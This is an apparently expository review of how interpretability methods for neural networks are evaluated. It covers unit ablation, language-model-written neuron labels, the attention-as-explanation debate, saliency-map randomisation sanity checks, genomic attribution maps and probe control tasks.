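(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

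where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean on all other classes. A score of 1 means that the unit is active for a single class, and 0 means that its average activation is the same for every class.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage ablating it did. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more harm, mainly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that interpreting networks through highly selective units may be misleading. They had measured selectivity for whole classes, and noted that the result might not apply to units selective for features, such as the objects and textures that Network Dissection tests for.

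Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but argued that this average hides losses in particular classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, while accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

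For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Part of this could be luck, because each unit's figure is its largest drop across 365 classes, each with only 200 test images. The study included a suitable control, removing random directions instead of units. Removing units did more damage to particular classes, so luck alone doesn't explain the result.

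Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the labels carry information about this damage. They gave a simple classifier a unit's IoU scores for all of Broden's concepts and had it predict which class would be harmed most by removing the unit. On units from networks it had not seen, it was right 38.67 per cent of the time, far better than a random choice among 365 classes. The full list of scores therefore carries some information about a unit's role, though the classifier was still wrong for most units. It also used much more information than the one label that Network Dissection keeps.

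In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from a layer of 512. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64 per cent, and without the top 20 it fell to 53.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Across all classes, removing the top 20 units for a class left an average accuracy of 53 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered average accuracy by only 3.6 points. These results show that each class depends on a small group of units, but the researchers chose the units by the damage their removal caused and looked at the labels afterwards, so the experiment doesn't test whether a label predicts the damage.

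Their experiment with an image generator does test this. They ranked its units by IoU with trees in the generated pictures and switched off the top 20, which removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels over 10,000 pictures and left buildings largely unchanged. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. The label predicted the effect in both cases, which is good evidence that these groups of units help to draw trees and doors. But nearly half the tree pixels remained, so other units also draw trees.

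*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that single-unit ablation can show whether selectivity matters in a trained network, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units. It also notes that removing a selective unit doesn't always hurt performance on the class the unit responds to most.

### Labels written by language models

Network Dissection is limited to a fixed vocabulary, whereas a language model can write any description. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on text passages and the neuron's activations on them. It then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) in a set of passages. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

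In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out a weakness in the choice of passages. Each score was based on only ten passages, five containing tokens that activated the neuron most and five drawn at random.

Suppose a neuron responds to letters followed by digits. Its strongest activations are on chess moves such as "Nf3", so the language model labels it "chess". For simplicity, each passage has a single activation from 0 to 10. The neuron's activations are 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8 on the five top passages and 0 on five random ones. The label predicts 10 for each chess passage and 0 for the others, so the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.99.

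Now suppose that ten new random passages include a part number in a repair manual, where the neuron's activation is 4, and a postcode, where it is 3. A third passage is about a chess champion but contains no moves, so the neuron is inactive. The label predicts 0, 0 and 10 for these three, and correctly predicts 0 for the other seven. The correlation is now −0.16. The label fails to predict the neuron's responses to the part number and the postcode, and wrongly predicts a response to the passage about the chess champion, but a sample of five random passages would seldom reveal either error.

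Huang and colleagues make a similar argument with a neuron that is labelled "years 2000 and 2001" but is active only on "2000", so half of the label is wrong. A test on five random passages can reveal the error only if at least one of them contains "2001". If a share p of passages contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test will miss the error about 99.5 per cent of the time.

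They therefore tested for both kinds of error directly. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the label, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active on them. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent valid and discarded the rest.

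Neuron labels in the top 0.6 per cent by GPT-4's own scoring were still far from accurate. On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the examples that fitted its label (precision), and 50 per cent of the examples that activated it fitted the label (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Random pairings of labels and neurons scored 0.00, so the labels do carry information.

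Choosing neurons by their labels worked only slightly better than choosing them at random. When Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the 16 neurons whose labels best matched a given explanation, F1 rose to 0.73. With 16 random neurons, it was 0.69.

The test is strict in that it counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, so a weak response matters as much as a strong one. OpenAI claimed only that explanations scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. An explanation could meet that standard and still fail to describe everything the neuron does.

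Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons have the effects that their labels suggest. Suppose a neuron is labeled "years", and the model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers replace the neuron's activation with the one from the same sentence with a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match. They found little or no sign of such effects. Inaccurate labels may not be the only reason, because a model could spread information about years over many neurons, so that replacing one has no visible effect. Huang and colleagues question whether single neurons are the right thing to label.

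### Scoring labels for latents

Researchers now apply the same approach to the latents of sparse autoencoders. In a common test, a language model is given the label and a mixture of passages, some that activate the latent and some that don't, and predicts which ones activate it. The test needs both kinds because most latents are inactive on almost all text. If a latent is active on one passage in a thousand, a model that always predicts "inactive" will be right on 99.9 per cent of random passages, regardless of the label.

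Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages solves that problem, but a label that is too broad can still score well. Suppose a latent responds only to dates of birth but is labelled "dates", and one in twenty random passages contains another kind of date. In a test with 20 active passages and 20 random inactive ones, the label would typically be wrong about one passage, for an accuracy of 97.5 per cent. If the inactive passages all contained other dates, the label would be wrong about all 20, and its accuracy would drop to 50 per cent.

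The newer methods that sample weaker activations help expose labels that are too narrow. They are less helpful for finding labels that are too broad, which requires passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent. The 2025 intruder test can't detect either fault because it doesn't use labels. High scores also need to be compared with a baseline, because labels for latents from networks with randomised weights can score well.

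## Is an explanation that looks right to people true of the model?

A heat map of a single photograph is harder to check than a label for a unit, because nobody knows in advance which pixels the model used. Researchers have often compared explanations with human judgments instead. For images, they looked at whether the bright region fell on the object. For text, they had people mark the words that justified the answer and scored explanations by how well they matched the marks. Both checks measure plausibility, but researchers often reported the results as measures of faithfulness.

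Suppose a classifier has learned to label any picture containing open water "boat", because nearly every boat in its training data was afloat. It correctly labels a photograph of a rowing boat on a lake. If a researcher paints out the boat, the label stays the same, but if the researcher replaces the lake with a lawn instead, the label changes. One explanation method produces a map of the original photograph that is bright over the lake and dark over the boat, and another produces a map that traces the boat's outline. The first map is faithful to the classifier and the second hides its flaw, but most people would prefer the second, and a score based on overlap with the boat would favour it too.

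Saliency maps that outline an object are easy to produce. Leavitt and Morcos point out that gradient-based methods naturally emphasise edges, which also catch people's attention. Such maps therefore tend to look sensible whether or not they reflect anything about the model, and some barely change when the model's parameters are replaced with random values.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to scoring explanations against human-marked evidence for a related reason. People mark the evidence they think a model should use. This is especially unhelpful when the model is wrong, because the marked evidence supports an answer it didn't give, and wrong answers need explaining as much as right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg also cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too readily.

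### The dispute over attention

The longest argument about plausible explanations concerned attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were common before transformers. Their main model computes a list of numbers hₜ for each word, called a hidden state, and combines these into a summary of the whole text:

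h = Σ αₜ hₜ

The attention weights αₜ are positive and add up to 1, and the model makes its prediction from h alone.

One negative film review in Jain and Wallace's data contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave it a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and put most of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace then found a different set of attention weights that put the attention on "was" and left the score at 0.01. Someone shown a heat map of the second set would conclude that the model had based its score on the word "was".

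Jain and Wallace ran two kinds of test on about ten datasets. The first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the output when the word is left out. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between attention and the gradient was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. In a simpler model, where each hidden state depends on only one word, the IMDb figure rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the low correlations, because each of its hidden states may contain information from every word in the text.

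The other tests changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when most of the weight was on a few words. For each text, Jain and Wallace also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words are strong evidence of the diagnosis.

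Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the conclusion from the altered weights. The model computes its weights with a component trained alongside the rest, but Jain and Wallace had detached that component and chosen new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so they had 179 weights to adjust and only one output to keep the same, which makes it unsurprising that they found alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another doesn't make the first one false.

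Wiegreffe and Pinter first fixed all the attention weights to be equal. On news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needed attention and the dataset could not show whether attention explains the model's predictions. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a good deal between models, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less remarkable.

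Next, they trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. The loss for each text was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the new model and b the original. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. A single set of parameters now had to work for every text, which removed most of the freedom they had objected to.

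The results support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On IMDb, one of these models had an average divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69, yet its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes records, a model with a similar divergence dropped to 0.690, which is lower than the score with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that attention is easy to manipulate in most of their datasets, but they think the original search considerably exaggerates how easy it is.

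Their best evidence for attention comes from a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. They imposed different sets of weights on it and measured its F1 score:

| Weights imposed on the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
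| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, and the alternative weights did much worse on three. The original weights therefore pick out informative words, which arbitrary weights would not do. But a word can be informative about the right answer even if this particular model did not rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the result as a measure of importance that does not depend on the model, so it does not show that the weights are faithful to the model.

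Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace changed the explanation of a single decision, which counts against attention if similar decisions on similar inputs must come from similar reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared whole models, which tests faithfulness if models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful, since two people can get the same sum right by different methods. A model trained to attend to different words may work differently, and then each attention map could be faithful to its own model.

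Later work has not resolved this. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that nobody can tell whether a very different attention map is an alternative explanation or a misleading one without knowing the plausible explanations for the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method did not produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the classification results may not carry over to harder tasks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Naim and Asher's *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024) argues that the formal case against attention was mistaken, and defends "efficient attention", which keeps only the components of the attention matrix that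 have an effect.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients are not ground truth and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that, given their results, anyone looking to attention for the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be cautious. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues explain in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that attention weights do show how much each hidden state contributes to the sum, but the network may already have mixed or moved the words' information among those states, so the word at a position with a large weight may not be the source of the information the model used.

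### Attention and embeddings in transformers

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, ran into the same problem in transformers. To learn how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", they first looked at attention maps. Tracing the activations through the layers, they found that those at each word's position soon became mixtures from several positions. By the middle layers, they were much less similar to the word's original embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the network. The researchers then shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically structured.

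If that holds up, a sensible-looking attention map is very weak evidence of anything. But the paper gives no figures for these experiments and doesn't explain how its authors decided that a map looked structured, so they may have judged this by eye too. Lower similarity to the original embedding also doesn't prove that a position no longer encodes its word, because a later layer could represent the same word in a different direction.

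Psychologists have compiled lists of properties that people associate with concepts, and researchers train a model to predict these properties from a word's embedding. Many take success as a sign that the language model has the corresponding knowledge. Abdelhalim and colleagues tested this method on BERT embeddings with several controls. On one list of 541 concepts, the real properties gave an F1 score of 0.25, shuffled properties 0.10, and random values 0.01. Predicting the list from itself gave only 0.27, so the method scores low even when the input contains the answers.

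The shuffled score (0.10) is less than half the real one (0.25), although the paper describes them as nearly the same. The shuffled score is also less than half the real one on the other two lists (0.06 against 0.18, and a correlation of 0.30 against 0.74). BERT's embeddings therefore contain information about the real properties. The shuffled result also shows that part of the score comes from the structure of the lists, so a score reported without this control would be hard to interpret.

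Another control replaced correct categories, such as a dog being an animal, with random ones, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. However, the other properties were still correct, so a small drop would be expected if categories make up a small part of the list. The result is a bigger problem for their original plan, because an overall score that barely changes when the categories are wrong cannot show that a model has learned the right ones.

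### Explanations in the model's own words

Language models can also explain their answers through a chain of thought, which is text produced before the answer that lays out steps appearing to lead to it. Jacovi and Goldberg discussed an earlier arrangement, in which a separate component learns from explanations written by people and then generates one for the model's decision. This training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, so it favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite work in which rationales generated after the fact increased people's trust in a system. There is more reason to expect a chain of thought to be faithful, because the model produces it first and its answer can depend on it, but it may still omit what decided the answer, and reading it more carefully won't reveal the omission. To test for such omissions, a researcher could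 add a hint to multiple-choice questions, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how many of the chains mention it. Madsen and colleagues include models that produce both a prediction and an explanation among three emerging approaches to interpretability. They warn that researchers took the faithfulness of earlier methods for granted and should not do the same with any of these.

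### Do saliency maps help people predict a model?

If a map of the important parts of an input shows people how a model works, it should help them predict what the model will do. Leavitt and Morcos discuss two studies that tested this. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017) used a model that answers questions about pictures. People who saw maps of the important regions of the picture, the important words in the question, or both were no better at predicting the model's behaviour. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps helped people predict a network's output on new images, but only slightly.

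Neither result shows why the process failed. The maps may have been unfaithful to the model, or accurate but too hard to use. A map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network responded to there, so a viewer who sees a dog's head highlighted still doesn't know whether its shape or its fur mattered. Leavitt and Morcos favour the first explanation, that the maps look meaningful to people but are unrelated to the model.

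Success would not have proved that the maps were faithful either. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, people can guess the answer "dog" from a map that is bright over the dog, even if the network actually recognised the dog's basket. These studies are still more informative than asking people whether a map looks right, because they check people's answers against the model's output, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the map.

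### Maps of DNA

Genomics researchers apply the same methods to models that read DNA, hoping to learn biology from them. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, surveyed 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. By their count, 86 per cent used a single interpretability method, nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate it, and 2.81 per cent tested its findings in the laboratory. Most reported one to three successful examples and did not say whether others had failed. A language model extracted these facts from the papers. In a check of 100 papers, it agreed with one of the researchers 98 per cent of the time.

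Zhou, Huang and Li then ran their own test on transcription factors, proteins that help control genes by binding to DNA. Each factor tends to bind to a characteristic short sequence, called a motif. The team trained three existing DNA models to predict whether each of five factors binds to a given stretch of DNA, and applied five interpretability methods to the predictions. Each method gives every position in the sequence an importance score.

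The methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The best-matched pair had an average rank correlation of 0.373, and another pair had −0.021. The researchers also compared the 20 highest-scoring positions from each method using intersection over union, the overlap measure used in Network Dissection. The highest average was 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that score share about 13 positions, so this pair agreed fairly well, although the researchers read the score as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. One of the five methods measures how strongly positions depend on one another rather than how much each one matters to the binding prediction. Even so, most pairs disagreed enough that a paper using one method could easily have reached a different conclusion with another.

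To compare the maps with known biology, the team took the motif-length stretch with the highest total importance and measured how much of it overlapped with the binding site recorded in a database. In the most capable of the three models, the overlap depended heavily on the transcription factor. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, the median overlap was above 0.5 for every method. For GATA1 and MAX, medians were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, although the team had chosen MAX as an easy case that any valid method should pass. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero for the vast majority of sequences.

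Good examples were still easy to find. The paper shows one map whose peak falls exactly on the binding site and another whose peaks all lie elsewhere. It reports that for most of the factors, maps that miss the site are far more common. If only 1 per cent of 1,000 maps were good, a researcher would still have ten to choose from, and most papers in the survey showed no more than three.

Zhou, Huang and Li recommend comparing maps with random importance scores, but don't report that baseline for their own overlap results. The comparison would matter most for the middling scores. They centred each sequence on the point where the experimental signal for binding was strongest, and binding sites often lie near that point. A rule that always picked the middle of the sequence might therefore do quite well without using the model.

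### Is known biology a fair test?

Checking whether a map finds the SP1 binding sites is a fair test for a biologist who wants to locate them, since a map that misses nearly every site is no use, whatever the reason. As a test of faithfulness, it has the same weakness as measuring overlap with the boat, because it compares the explanation with what the model ought to have used.

The model is most likely to have used something other than the motif for SP1 and TBP, the two factors with near-zero overlap. Of the four letters in DNA, SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. A model could often predict binding from the proportion of these letters without recognising the motif, and Zhou, Huang and Li chose the two factors partly to test for this. A faithful map of such a model would spread importance over the whole sequence and score close to zero for overlap. The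 researchers suggest that letter frequencies confound the explanations, but their results fit equally well with faithful explanations of a model that relies on those frequencies.

They also masked positions in order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction fell, a test that requires no knowledge of biology. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction stayed high under all five methods, and they concluded that none of the methods reliably identifies what drives it. But if the model responds to the overall proportion of letters, no small set of positions drives the prediction, so even a perfect ranking might do poorly on this test. Shuffling the letters of each sequence would help distinguish these possibilities, because it destroys the motif but leaves the proportions unchanged. If the model still predicted that SP1 would bind, it could not be relying on the motif, and a map that missed the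 motif might be correct.

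## Do saliency maps and probes change when the network is untrained?

A researcher can check whether an explanation depends on what a model learned, even without knowing which evidence the model used. The researcher repeats the analysis on an untrained network with the same design and random parameters. If the method returns the same explanation for both networks, the explanation must come from the input, the network's design or the method itself, so it is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

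An explanation that changes with the network can still be wrong. For example, a program could use the network's parameters to seed a random number generator and draw the output as a heat map. It would produce a different map for each network, but the maps would be meaningless.

### Randomising the weights layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this control to the most popular saliency methods. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing. They randomised the weights of the layer nearest the output and recomputed the map, then randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until every layer was random. This took 17 steps in Inception v3. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest as trained, and got similar results.

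Most of these methods start from the gradient. Integrated gradients compares the image x with a baseline x′, usually a completely black picture, and gives pixel i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the class score. The integral averages the gradient over a series of images that brighten from the baseline to the real picture. Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. At every ReLU, a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative, it discards negative gradients.

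| Method | How it scores the input | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score at each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients and added up | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Slope multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope multiplied by the pixel's difference from the baseline | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
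| Guided backpropagation | Slope, with negative gradients discarded on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation produced virtually the same map whether the network was trained or had completely random weights. A doctor therefore could not have learned from the map how the trained network judged age.

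Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps using four measures. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels; one kept the signs of the scores and the other ignored them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth compares the directions of the maps' edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared random noise with the saliency maps of 50 photographs. Each measure averaged within 0.005 of zero.

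The results depended heavily on how similarity was measured. With integrated gradients on Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps remained similar to the originals by the other three measures, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the map for one photograph after several more randomization steps. Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing. They count GradCAM among the methods that pass, but by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which fails.

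### Shuffled labels and edge detectors

Their other test compared a network trained on correctly labelled images with one trained on the same images with the labels shuffled. They trained the second network until it got more than 95 per cent of its training examples right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. If a method gives the same explanation of a CT scan whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

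Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient × input also kept the digit's shape, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations. The shape survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values. A black pixel has the value zero, so it scores zero for any network, and even a random gradient produces a map shaped like the digit.

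An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which responded least to randomisation.

Adebayo and colleagues worked out why edges stand out for a very small network. The network slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. Across a patch of even colour, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, different ReLUs are active and the gradient changes, even if the filter is random. The researchers suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deeper networks.

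### Similarity depends on how it is measured

An earlier workshop paper by most of the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), claimed more broadly that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones, both visually and quantitatively. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that the quantitative results were misleading for integrated gradients, a method they had helped to invent.

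Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of them a score of zero, whatever the network. Two lists that share many zeros have a high rank correlation when all their other values are positive, even if those values are unrelated. In a simulation with random positive numbers, the correlation exceeded 0.8 when the lists shared zeros in half their positions. The workshop paper ignored the signs of the scores, which made all the non-zero values positive, and found correlations close to 1.

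When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. It could hardly fall further while they ignored the signs, because both maps multiply by the same pixel values. Digits multiplied by two unrelated random vectors had an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. Comparing with pure noise, as the later paper's calibration does, can't show this lower limit, because noise doesn't share the image's dark pixels.

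The later paper reported both signed and unsigned correlations, which is why its result for integrated gradients was mixed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim that integrated gradients is trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy. They also agreed that a map that hides the signs can mislead viewers, who see the picture and not the scores.

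### The task matters too

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. The right map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same, since there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps will then look alike even if the method responds properly to the network.

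They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should differ from an untrained one. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always the object from a fixed group that included espresso. A network trained on these pairs was about 77 per cent accurate. In the published examples, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random one. On tasks with altered digits, guided backpropagation again gave different maps for trained and random networks.

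Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned. The evidence is example maps for two methods, without similarity scores over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show how reliably this happens. If a trained and a random network give the same map of an ordinary photograph, such as one of a bird, a viewer still can't learn anything about training from that map, even if the method would have distinguished trained from random networks on a different task.

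### What a faithful map should keep

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One problem is that noise gets the best scores. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance between corresponding patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to its minimum. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their success in the test may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

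Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. The researchers' theorem implies, for example, that when the weights are random, a group of activations has only about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from a group of the same size that is at least ten times as strong.

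ResNet-34, an image network, has skip connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation should stay nearly the same if the network's behaviour does.

They also compared the results with an occlusion test. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below all three under randomisation. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that some of the team had helped to invent, also did substantially better than those three. They acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect standard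 too, because it creates unnatural images and the result depends on how the regions are covered.

None of these critics disputes that an explanation must depend on the model it explains. Binder and colleagues would still use the test to check whether randomisation has any effect, but not to choose between methods that pass. A failure is most informative when the network is completely random and the image contains several things the network could have relied on.

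Passing the randomisation test shows only that a model's saliency maps depend on its weights, but papers still draw stronger conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low unsigned rank correlation between a new model's maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

### Why a probe can succeed on random embeddings

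A probe can learn to label parts of speech from an untrained language model that represents each word by a list of random numbers. The list for "quickly" contains nothing about adverbs, but it is the same every time the word occurs and differs from the list for every other word, so the probe can learn from labelled sentences that it goes with the label "adverb". Many words have the same part of speech nearly every time they appear, so a probe that has memorised the vocabulary will also do well on new sentences.

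Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, put the point more generally. If a representation preserves all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. To measure how much a probe can memorise, they gave it a control task with meaningless answers. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be a preposition, for example. The probe can't learn such tags from grammar, so it has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then define

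selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The probes took as input activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection annotated for grammar. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each grammatical tag. The other probes first pass the activations through a hidden layer, which lets them learn more complicated rules.

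| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is little evidence of what ELMo represents. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help, as selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

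The results were worse for predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. In the control version of this task, each word in the vocabulary always had the same one of three correct answers: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may identify words more easily from the first layer, which could explain its slightly higher accuracy there.

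### What selectivity leaves out

The control task removes the real task's meaning, but it also changes what the probe has to do. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example of "love", which is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. In the control task, the word always has the same tag, so the probe never needs the context and the best strategy is pure memorisation. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks therefore reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and the tasks' different demands.

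The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which prompts the language model itself, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags is due entirely to the probe. The representation also contributes by identifying the word, which the probe needs.

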